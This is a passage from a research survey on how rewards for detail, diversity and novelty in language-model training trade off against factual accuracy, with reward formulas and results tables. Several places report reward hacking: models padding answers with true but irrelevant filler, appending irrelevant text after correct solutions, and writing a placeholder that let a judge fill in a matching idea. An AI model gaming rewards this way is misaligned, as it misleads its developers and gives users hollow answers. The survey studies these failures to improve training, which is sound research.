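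In this study, "diversity" means different wordings of the same answer. Huang and colleagues measured it by having another model reword the reference answers, then checking how likely the trained model was to produce those rewordings. People confirmed that 2,000 of them were valid. The results show that the trained model became more likely to produce correct paraphrases, but not whether it also became more likely to give false answers.

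### How far the mathematics results carry over to facts

In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong final answer, so checking the answer also catches many errors in the reasoning. This works less well for factual prose, where a correct answer can appear beside a false claim. For example, a model asked when Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize might reply, "1911, the year after the French Academy of Sciences elected her." The date is correct, but the Academy never elected her. A checker that looks only for the date would accept the response, and a bonus for unusual text would reward the false remark as much as a true one.

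Mathematics also allows more harmless variety than factual questions do, because a model can correctly prove the same result with algebra or with geometry. A question about a birth year has one right answer and often only one way to reach it, so useful variety must come from the wording or from other true facts. SPADER's questions are therefore a better guide to factual writing than DIVER's, although a list of names is much simpler than a biography.

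Exploration may also help less with recalling facts than with mathematics. A model that finds an unusual method for solving one equation can use it on others, whereas rewarding a correct guess at an obscure person's birth year reinforces one fact and perhaps the habit of guessing. None of these studies tested this difference, but it gives reason to doubt that the accuracy gains in mathematics would appear in answers recalled from memory.

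Some of the risk depends on which part of the response earns the bonus. Outcome-based exploration counts only final answers, and SPADER counts only names it can match against a list, so neither rewards the model for adding unchecked remarks. DIVER measures diversity across the whole text but checks only the answer. So did the versions of DARLING and DQO in which the model learned to add irrelevant text after a correct solution. To use a DIVER-style bonus safely for factual prose, a developer would need to check every claim that can raise the diversity score.

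## Training with rewards for accuracy and for more facts

Several research groups have trained models to write long factual answers, checking every claim against retrieved documents. They count the supported and unsupported claims that models make under different rewards, so their results are the most direct evidence on whether rewarding more content leads a model to invent details.

However, these rewards target the level of detail in each answer, not diversity across answers. A model that writes eight identical biographies of Marie Curie, each with forty true claims, produces a lot of detail but no diversity. The results are still relevant to diversity rewards, but only by inference, because both kinds of reward push a model past the best-known facts about a subject.

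### How preference training added false claims

Models of human preferences tend to favour longer, more detailed answers without checking the details. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy. They used DPO to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on pairs of its own responses, which it had rated for how well they followed instructions. A judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 72.9% of the time.

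After training, the model's biographies averaged 24.6 correct claims and 35.0 false ones, up from 21.1 and 26.8. Only 3.5 of the 11.7 added claims were correct (30%), compared with 44% of the claims in the original biographies.

The effect depended on the questions. On FAVA, a mixed set of information-seeking questions, the same training added 6.9 correct claims per answer and only 1.0 false claims. Many of the biographies are about obscure people, so the model probably ran out of reliable facts sooner when writing them.

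When Lin and colleagues added preference pairs chosen for factual precision to the training data, false claims per biography fell from 35.0 to 30.3, while correct claims fell only from 24.6 to 23.7. The judge model rated the answers about as highly as before.

Lin and colleagues also found that training on more accurate text can make a model less accurate. A smaller Llama 2 model wrote biographies with a precision of 39%, or 55% when it could look up documents. They then trained it with DPO to prefer the biographies written with documents over those written without. Its precision without documents fell to 23.5%. They suggest that the preferred biographies contained facts the model hadn't already learned, so DPO trained it to state unfamiliar things. A reward for unusual facts could have the same effect, even if every rewarded fact is true.

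Newer models can also become less accurate when the reward doesn't measure factual accuracy. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a judge model's rating of overall quality as the reward. The share of unsupported claims in the model's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.

### Rewarding supported claims

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reward precision, detail level and relevance together. If F is the number of supported claims in a response and T is the total number of claims, then

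reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × B

B is 1 if a judge model prefers the response to a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance. Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero but gives longer answers a small advantage. A response whose only claim is true gets 0.5 from the first term, while a response with twenty claims, all true, gets 0.95.

Suppose a model writes two biographies of Curie. The focused one makes 25 claims, of which 20 are supported, and the judge prefers it to the reference. The padded one makes 42 claims, of which 36 are supported, but many are about the general history of chemistry, and the judge prefers the reference. With μ = 0.1, the rewards are:

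| Biography | F/(T + 1) | ln(1 + F) | B | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.77 | 3.04 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| Padded | 0.84 | 3.61 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.20 |

The focused biography wins without the detail term and loses with it.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several versions of this reward. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

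| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

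Every version made the model state more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones than it did before training. With all three terms and λ = 0.1, supported claims rose by 88% and unsupported claims fell by 23%.

The detail term still added errors. Setting λ to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones compared with rewarding only precision and relevance. About 71% of the extra claims were supported, far more than the 30% in the Llama 2 biographies.

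The formula helps explain why the extra claims were fairly reliable. Without the detail term, adding one more claim to the focused biography raises the expected reward only if the claim's chance of being supported is above F/(T + 1), or 77%. With the detail term at λ = 0.1, this threshold drops to 68%, but a claim less likely than that to be supported still lowers the expected reward.

### True claims that don't answer the question

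The model rewarded for precision and detail but not relevance had the highest precision. It also had the lowest win rate, because it filled its answers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Its precision rose partly because it wrote about things on which it was less likely to make a mistake.

The relevance term reduced this padding but did not eliminate it, and with λ = 0.1 the win rate was again below 50%. Even the version trained without a detail term may have moved towards easier, more general facts. On Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, its supported claims per answer rose from 7.8 to 20.2 and its precision from 22% to 55%, yet GPT-4o preferred the new answers only 47% of the time. The model is unlikely to have learned that many obscure facts from training on other questions.

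*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tested a reward of this kind and counted *filler claims*, which are true but don't address the prompt. Filler claims appeared in about two fifths of the long responses from every method that answered at length. The reward rose with the number of filler claims, and the relevance term was too small to counteract this. One reason may be that GRPO uses only differences in reward within a group, so the relevance term has no effect if the judge prefers every response in the group to the reference, or none of them.

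A possible remedy is to change what counts towards precision. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) builds on rewards that use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. A response can cover every point and still contain a lot of poor material, so the method also measures precision, defined as the share of the response's content that is both correct and necessary. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and rubric coverage. If 16 of the padded biography's supported claims are filler, its precision under this definition falls from 36/42 (0.86) to 20/42 (0.48). The focused biography stays at 0.80 if all its supported claims are necessary.

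### Counting every claim, true or false

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a long answer 1 point if every claim in it is supported and 0 otherwise. They subtract up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for giving little information. The version they adopted also checks a summary of the model's reasoning, and the table shows results for that version before and after training. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share supported.

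| Test | Model | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | MiMo-7B | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85% → 94% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| Questions about a supplied text | Qwen3-4B | 8.5 → 4.2 | 84% → 93% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies | MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19% → 27% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| Biographies | Qwen3-4B | 16.6 → 8.0 | 29% → 76% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact (general topics) | MiMo-7B | 23.3 → 15.9 | 85% → 91% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
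| LongFact (general topics) | Qwen3-4B | 22.6 → 14.7 | 90% → 97% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

On the first two tests, the number of claims fell by roughly half. Precision rose in all six cases, but in five of them the model also stated fewer supported claims. The penalty for giving little information was evidently too weak to prevent this. Some of the drop on biographies came from refusals, with Qwen3-4B declining about 30% of these questions after training and MiMo-7B about 20%.

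Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to encourage longer answers. One rewarded the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. This failed to increase the number of claims, and they suspect that the judge kept preferring the shorter, more accurate answers. The other added a score for length:

claim-count score = (claims in the response) / (claims in the original model's response)

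with a maximum of 1. This did make the answers longer, but accuracy was the lowest of all the variants on all three tests.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also rewarded making more claims but kept precision at 67%, most likely because their detail term counts only supported claims. Adding a false claim to the focused biography lowers their reward by about 0.03, because it reduces precision and earns nothing for detail. The claim-count score counts all claims, so the same false claim raises it as much as a true one would.

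The all-or-nothing accuracy score makes this worse. Suppose the question is about someone obscure, and every sampled biography contains at least one error. All of them get 0 for accuracy, so if they are equally well formatted, they differ only in their claim-count scores. GRPO then reinforces the biography with the most claims, even if the extra claims are all invented.

The two studies also used different models, questions and checkers, so this explanation is plausible but not proven. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, changing only whether the detail term counts all claims or just the supported ones.

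### Rewarding only answers with no detected errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues also use an all-or-nothing reward, but their model kept nearly all its correct detail. A retriever finds passages related to the response, and a second language model looks for contradictions between the two. The response gets 1 if there are none and 0 if there is even one. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | AlpacaEval score |
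|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Judge's rating of quality | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 53.9% |

The all-or-nothing reward cut the share of unsupported claims by 39.3%, and the judge model on AlpacaEval chose the trained model's answers almost as often as before. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

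The VeriScore reward, which gives partial credit for each supported claim, did almost as well on precision but made the answers much less appealing. The model trained with it wrote general, obviously true statements and irrelevant facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a similar loss when they left out the relevance term. When they included it, the win rate fell below 50% only with the larger weight on detail, so rewards with partial credit don't always make answers worse.

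The all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for detail, so adding even a very reliable claim lowers the expected reward. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing the check, independently of the others, a response with 14 claims passes 49% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21% of the time. Only the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, preserves detail. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the weight of that penalty to 0.001 in one experiment, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers. A weight of 0.003 prevented this.

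Another weakness is that the check only detects contradictions and does not require support for a claim. A biography with an invented childhood friend can get full marks if no retrieved passage contradicts it. The share of unsupported claims still fell in a separate evaluation that required support, so the model did not exploit this weakness much. A diversity bonus could make the weakness more dangerous, because invented details that nobody has written about would be both unusual and hard to contradict.

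### Rewarding the facts a model already knows

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the variety among sampled answers to decide which facts a single answer should contain. Before training, they sample eight varied answers to each question from the original model. They split these into claims, check the claims against Wikipedia, and merge the supported ones into a checklist. One sampled biography of Curie might mention her X-ray units and another might mention her birth in Warsaw, and both facts would go on the list.

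During training, a response earns a recall reward for the share of the checklist's facts it states correctly, and a precision reward for the share it gets right among the checklist facts it attempts. If a checklist has 20 facts and a response gets 12 right, contradicts 2 and leaves out 6, its recall is 12/20, or 0.60, and its precision is 12/14, or 0.86. A separate model estimates how likely each claim in the response is to be true, including claims that aren't on the checklist. The truthfulness reward is the average of these estimates.

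Li, Wang and colleagues tested different weights for these rewards on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the table, recall measures the number of supported claims against a fixed target of 32 for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact.

| Reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 61.4% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% |
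| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 79.3% | 63.3% |
| Both, equal weight | 55.2% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 77.6% |

When trained with only the checklist, the model wrote more but was slightly less precise, because nothing penalised false claims outside the list. Training with only the truthfulness reward raised precision sharply, but the model gave far fewer facts on LongWiki. Combining the two improved both measures on both tests.

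They also compared their checklist method with a reward that added the number of claims to a precision score, starting from a fine-tuned version of the model. On LongWiki, rewarding precision alone raised precision from 53% to 65% but lowered recall from 50% to 47%. With the claim count added, both rose from their starting levels, precision to 57% and recall to 62%. Rewarding more claims therefore doesn't always lower precision below its starting level, although much of the gain from rewarding precision alone was lost. The checklist method did better on both measures, with 60% precision and 66% recall.

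The checklist rewards extra facts only if the model can produce them and Wikipedia supports them. This avoids the problem in *FLAME*, where training favoured facts the model didn't know. However, a model earns no checklist reward for a correct fact that none of the eight samples contained.

### Leaving doubtful claims out of the answer

*Only Say What You Know* separates what a model considers from what it tells the user. Its method, calibration-aware generation, uses training examples instead of a reward. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step. The researchers label a step reliable if a large enough share of its claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to omit or soften anything from an unreliable step, without adding anything new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised precision from 68% to 80%.

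The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers, so it learns to label its own steps and leave out the doubtful ones. In a further stage, called distillation, smaller models learn from a larger one trained this way.

The paper derives a rule for where to draw the line. If a true claim is worth u₁ to the reader and a false one costs u₂, including a claim helps when its probability of being true is at least

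u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

If a false claim does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the model should include only claims that are at least 75% likely to be true. The right amount of detail therefore depends on the use. For example, a medical answer should contain fewer doubtful claims than a list of ideas for the reader to look up.

The researchers also reran the VeriScore and all-or-nothing rewards. These are averages over five sets of questions:

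| Model | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | VeriScore reward | 60.3% | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | All-or-nothing reward | 62.7% | 76.2% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Calibration-aware | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Calibration-aware, then distillation | 69.7% | 76.8% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.9% | 67.7% | 61.5% |
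| Llama-3.1-8B | VeriScore reward | 63.0% | 80.6% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All-or-nothing reward | 62.6% | 81.0% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Calibration-aware | 70.4% | 79.0% | 71.8% |

Calibration-aware training raised precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points in these models. Recall also rose for Llama but fell by a few points for the Qwen models. The recall figures may understate the loss of detail, because recall stops rising once a response reaches the expected number of supported claims. If that number is 20, cutting an answer from 40 supported claims to 20 leaves recall at 100%. The Qwen models' answers became 56–63% shorter, a much larger drop than the one in their recall.

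The two rewards did much worse in the rerun than in the studies that introduced them. Chen, Asai and colleagues reported that the all-or-nothing reward cut Qwen3-8B's share of unsupported claims in biographies from 76% to 46%. In the rerun, the share went from 69% to 70%. The rerun used different training questions and a different checker, and it comes from a paper promoting a competing method. Even so, the gap is large enough that the 39% reduction may depend heavily on the training setup.

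### Rewards for declining to answer

A model that doesn't know a fact can also say so. If a reward gives 1 for a correct answer and the same lower score for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer.

If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns 2*p* − 1 on average. If declining to answer earns a reward of *a*, guessing is better only when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2. The table shows the results of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different values of *a*. The model answered questions from the CRAG benchmark with the help of retrieved documents.

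| Reward for declining | Guess if p is above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for declining from −1 to 0 removed 20.1 points of wrong answers and only 3.7 points of correct ones. Raising it further to 0.5 removed more correct answers than wrong ones, as the formula predicts, because the model should then decline questions it is more likely to get right than wrong.

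The effect can depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 0.1 for declining to answer a short question, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, MiMo-7B's wrong answers fell from 61.5% to 27.9%, and its correct answers rose from 36.5% to 45.9%. In a related experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer, but the model declined none of the unanswerable questions when the test prompts left out this instruction.

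Declining a whole question works poorly when the answer is long, because the model usually knows some of the facts. In *Only Say What You Know*, a method that trains models to abstain lowered Qwen3-8B's F1 from 65.6% to 30.2%.

### What happens to variety across samples

In their main results, these studies count claims within single answers and do not measure how much several answers to the same prompt differ. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Wei and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and kept the most common one. With the original Llama model, more samples meant more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. After training that rewarded only correctness, this voting helped much less. Voting can correct an error only if the samples disagree, so the training may have made the model repeat its mistakes more consistently, though Wei and colleagues did not measure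 this directly.

Rewards for detail could plausibly reduce diversity too. Li, Wang and colleagues score the recall of every response to a question against the same checklist. A model that maximised this reward would put all the listed facts into each answer, so eight biographies that used to cover different parts of Curie's life could end up covering the same parts. This would help someone who reads only one biography, but a second would add little.

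A reward could instead give more credit for a supported claim that few other samples contain. SPADER does this for names in search results, but none of these studies applied it to the claims in a long answer.

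## Training models to propose novel research ideas

A fact-checker can compare a claim in a biography with existing documents, but this doesn't work for a new research idea because nobody yet knows whether it is right. Instead of accuracy, studies therefore usually score *feasibility*, meaning whether people could carry out the idea with the resources they have.

Feasibility is a poor substitute for accuracy. Suppose a model proposes a coating that would make solar panels last longer. The proposal could fail in three ways:

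- The coating needs a material that nobody can make in quantity, so the idea is infeasible.
- The proposal cites a durability test that never took place, which is a false statement about existing work.
- Another group published the same coating years ago under a different name, so the proposal presents an old idea as new.

A study that reports only the novelty and feasibility of proposals doesn't show how often they contain false statements or invented citations. A proposal's feasibility doesn't determine its factual accuracy, and even a feasible proposal may rest on invented citations.

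### The trade-off between novelty and feasibility

The simplest novelty reward measures an idea's distance from the literature. In *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), a program retrieves four related papers and computes their average embedding similarity to the idea. The reward is 1 if the average is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, plus 1 for following the required format. Training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on this reward raised its average novelty score from 49.4 to 62.1.

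The paper gives no feasibility or accuracy results for the trained model. Its novelty reward, like the reward for new word sequences in summaries, does not depend on whether the text is true. The model could earn it by proposing an idea on an unrelated subject or by restating an old idea in sufficiently different words. Describing earlier work accurately may even lower the reward, because it probably makes the proposal more similar to that work.

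Li, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *LDC*, trained separate reward models for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness (how likely the idea is to achieve its aim). The training data came from papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and from their peer reviews. Reviewers had scored novelty directly for only some of the papers, so a Llama model inferred the remaining novelty scores and all the feasibility and effectiveness scores.

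Each quality also has a controller, a learned matrix W that changes the language model's internal activations M:

M′ = M + εWM

A user can change ε, the strength of the controller, after training. The controller has no effect at ε = 0. Raising ε from 1 to 4 for the novelty controller raised GPT-4's average novelty rating from 6.4 to 7.3 and lowered its feasibility rating from 6.1 to 4.9. At ε = 2, feasibility had already fallen to 5.8, while novelty was still 6.4.

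These figures show the effect of a setting used during writing, not of giving novelty more weight in the training reward. The size of the drop is also uncertain. The paper's main results give a feasibility of 5.3 for the model with only the novelty controller, apparently at a strength of 1, where the other experiment gives 6.1. The main results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model are:

| Controllers in use | Novelty | Feasibility |
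|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Novelty | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Feasibility | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| All three, fixed strengths | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| All three, adjusted for each sentence | 6.2 | 6.4 |

Used alone, the novelty controller raised novelty but lowered feasibility, and the feasibility controller did the opposite. Using all three controllers raised both scores. In the last row, a small network adjusts the controllers' strengths so that the experimental plan can put more weight on feasibility than the method description does. Experts who rated ideas based on 30 papers also scored this version higher than the model without controllers on both novelty (5.7 against 5.2) and feasibility (6.4 against 5.7). A system that steers towards feasibility as well as novelty can therefore avoid the trade-off that appears when it pushes for novelty alone.

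Including feasibility in a combined score doesn't always prevent it from falling. *FlowPIE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates many ideas, recombines them, and repeatedly keeps those that a judge model scores highest on qualities including novelty and feasibility. The method involves no training. On a set of biomedical papers, this selection raised the novelty score from 0.750 to 0.825 but lowered feasibility from 0.136 to 0.105. A competing system, VirSci, scored lower on both (0.716 and 0.075), so less novel ideas aren't necessarily more feasible.

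### Rewarding a match with a published idea

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, avoid scoring novelty during training, because they think language models are better at detecting similarity. They use papers from ICLR and NeurIPS that appeared after the model's training data ended. For each paper, the procedure is:

1. A language model extracts the paper's research question, leaving out the solution.
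2. The model in training, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, proposes several ideas for answering it.
3. Two judge models, called analysts, break each idea and the paper's abstract into their main components and debate whether the methods match.
4. A third judge model reads the debate and gives a reward of 1 for a match or 0 otherwise.

The debate is meant to prevent reward hacking. In earlier versions, the model sometimes wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge could see the abstract, so it filled in the missing idea, found that it matched and gave the full reward.

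On 177 examples labelled by experts, 85% of the matches that a single judge accepted were real. The debate accepted no false matches, but it accepted only 30% of the real ones. Its 100% precision is probably too high an estimate, because Salimi and colleagues used the same examples to choose between designs.

In the final test, experts rated ideas for 30 open research questions, and a judge model rated ideas for questions from ICLR papers. "Best of ten" means the trained model wrote ten ideas and chose the one it judged most novel.

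| Rater | Model | Novelty (1–5) | Feasibility (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Original | 2.83 | 3.29 |
| Experts | Trained, best of ten | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Judge model | Original | 3.77 | 4.02 |
| Judge model | Trained, one idea | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Judge model | Trained, best of ten | 4.28 | 3.92 |

Salimi and colleagues describe the trained model's ideas as both more novel and more feasible, but the experts rated the original model's ideas slightly more feasible. The choice among ten ideas may explain part of the novelty gain, but not all of it if the judge model's ratings are right, because the trained model's single ideas also scored higher on novelty, though lower on feasibility.

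This reward offers some protection against infeasible and old ideas, because the matching paper describes work that researchers carried out and that the model can't have copied from its training data. However, a good idea that nobody has published gets no reward. The judges also compare each idea with just one abstract and don't check its claims about other papers, so they can miss a false description of earlier work.

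### Checking each part of a proposal

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write proposals for multi-year research. "Night science" is the loose, intuitive side of research, as opposed to the orderly testing of hypotheses. The model is given the title of a US National Science Foundation grant and takes up to five steps, such as searching for papers, simulating a debate between experts or challenging a common assumption. It chooses how adventurous to make most of these steps.

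A judge model then splits the finished proposal into separate ideas, each with an experimental plan. It scores each idea from 1 to 5 for *precedence*, meaning its distance from earlier work, by comparing it with a paper retrieved for that idea. It also scores the idea's relevance to the topic, and uses a retrieved paper to help judge the feasibility of the plan. The reward is

(average precedence + average relevance + lowest feasibility) / 3

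Scoring the ideas separately makes it harder for an old one to go unnoticed in a long proposal. Using the lowest feasibility score prevents easy phases from making up for an impossible one. If three phases score 5, 4 and 1, the average is 3.3 but the lowest is 1.

Unlike a gated bonus, this formula still lets novelty make up for low feasibility. A proposal that scores 5 for precedence, 5 for relevance and 1 for its least feasible phase gets 3.67, while one that scores 3, 4 and 3 gets 3.33. Training would therefore favour the proposal with a phase that the judge considers infeasible.

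To test originality, Kargupta and colleagues compared the model's proposals with reference proposals that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from information about funded projects. GPT-5.1 also judged which proposal in each pair was more original, after seeing the retrieved paper closest to each. Qwen3-8B won 2.5% of these comparisons before training and 56.3% after. When the model was trained with the same reward but could not choose how adventurous to be, it won 46.6%, so the reward and the multi-step process probably account for most of the gain. The full method also covered a wider range of research approaches.

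They did not report feasibility for the finished proposals. Their results therefore don't show whether using the lowest feasibility score kept the ideas practical.

### Old ideas that judges accept as new

Judge models are a weak safeguard against old ideas. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on submissions to ICLR. Each pair contained a highly rated paper that reviewers had praised for originality and either a low-rated paper that reviewers had found unoriginal or an idea from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study assumed that the generated ideas were less novel than the highly rated papers. To check this assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing the sources, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong. The professor preferred the human idea every time and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

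Small changes to the judge's prompt had large effects. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not. Leaving out the reviewers and asking only which idea was novel lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below chance. Removing a warning against giving credit for trivial changes made every judge worse at comparing human ideas with generated ones.

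Showing the judge related papers helped only some models and sometimes caused errors. One judge correctly described an idea as a "broad composition of known components", then called it novel after seeing papers that apparently lacked that combination. In another case, a judge rejected an idea because the retrieved papers covered its two parts separately, although reviewers had found the idea original. A stronger model with unlimited literature searches scored 11 points below the best judge that received only five abstracts. These results are a problem for Night Science, which compares each idea with a single retrieved paper.

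When Sternlicht and colleagues used judges to compare two idea-generating models, changing the prompt moved one model's share of wins by up to 29 points. The originality gain from Night Science is larger, so the prompt is unlikely to explain all of it. Smaller differences between versions of the method are less reliable.

Other studies found related weaknesses in judge models. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports that judges strongly avoid labelling ideas "not novel", even with a scoring guide and related papers. Asking them to explain their verdicts may not help, because *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found systematic mismatches between judges' reasoning about novelty and their final verdicts. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) gave a judge 26 pairs, each containing an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. The judge rated the rewrite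 higher in ten pairs, and access to retrieved papers did not prevent such errors.

Judges may also reward vagueness. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a model generate ideas from papers published before June 2023, then looked for similar papers from the next 30 months. Each idea's score depended on the citations and venue of its best match. Among ideas generated after a literature search, those a judge rated more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). The method explains part of this correlation, since an original idea may have no match because nobody has pursued it yet. But many of the highly rated ideas without a match were vague proposals for "holistic frameworks" or "unified approaches". The judge also gave higher novelty ratings to ideas written without a literature search (7.11, against 6.68).

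Copying can be hard to spot even in a detailed proposal. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. The experts found that 24% were paraphrases of existing work or borrowed heavily from it, without acknowledgement. Automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate for catching this. A reward based on distance from retrieved papers could encourage such disguised copying, although the study didn't test one.

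### False statements about earlier work

None of these studies of novelty rewards measured whether training made models invent more citations or misdescribe more papers. The closest evidence is one example from Night Science, about using AI to improve online video lectures. One version of the model received an extra reward for exploratory steps, which raised its share of originality wins from 56.3% to 61.6%. This version proposed virtual teachers that make deliberate mistakes for students to find. Kargupta and colleagues considered this the most novel of the four proposals they compared, but they found inconsistent citations and unverifiable figures in it, including an improvement of 3.5 standard deviations in how much students remember. They reported no such problems in the other three, but one topic is too little evidence to show that the extra reward caused them.

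*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 that cite at least one work that doesn't exist. Most of these papers were from 2025. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented references from references to real papers with the wrong authors, title or other details. Neither study links the errors to novelty rewards.

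A reward could include checks for these errors. Night Science already retrieves a paper for each idea, and a similar search could test whether the works a proposal cites exist and support its claims about them. The current reward in Night Science scores only the ideas and experimental plans, so a false claim in the background section does not directly affect the score.

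## What measurements of released models show

Most of the experiments so far trained a model with one particular reward. Released models have gone through several kinds of training, so measuring them shows how diversity and accuracy change under the methods developers actually use. It shows much less about why they change, because two finished models may differ in size, training data, reward and usual answer length, any of which could affect diversity and accuracy. Comparing checkpoints, the saved versions of one model from successive stages of training, removes some of these differences, but each stage usually brings new data as well as a new method.

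### Where one family of models loses its diversity

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. All of them descend from one base model, which has learned only to continue text. There are three lineages:

- Think first imitates about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning, written by two other models. It then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning.
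- Instruct starts from Think's first checkpoint and repeats the three stages with broader data, including answers from several OpenAI models without the reasoning.
- RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The imitation stage is called supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, removed any reasoning, and measured the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table shows how much each stage changed diversity, as a percentage of the base model's level.

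| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct lost a large part during DPO. Instruct's −38% is a partial recovery, because it started from a checkpoint that had already lost 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early drop to the similarity of its two teachers. This is plausible, but the two training datasets also differ in other ways, and there is only one lineage of each model to compare.

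Variety of wording did not fall in the same way. On story prompts, Think's stories became more similar, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20, but their wording became more varied, with the score for distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80.

Reinforcement learning restored about 5% of the diversity that Think had lost, mostly on code and summaries. It rewarded correct answers, with no diversity bonus or KL penalty. On five of six tasks where a program can check the answer, both diversity and single-attempt accuracy rose during this stage, though some of the increases were tiny. On the programming test HumanEval, for example, diversity rose from 0.081 to 0.117 and accuracy from 86.5% to 87.7%. Rewarding correctness therefore doesn't always reduce diversity further. One possible reason is that Think had little diversity left to lose. Instruct, by contrast, lost 37% of the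 base model's diversity on GSM8K's school math problems during the same stage.

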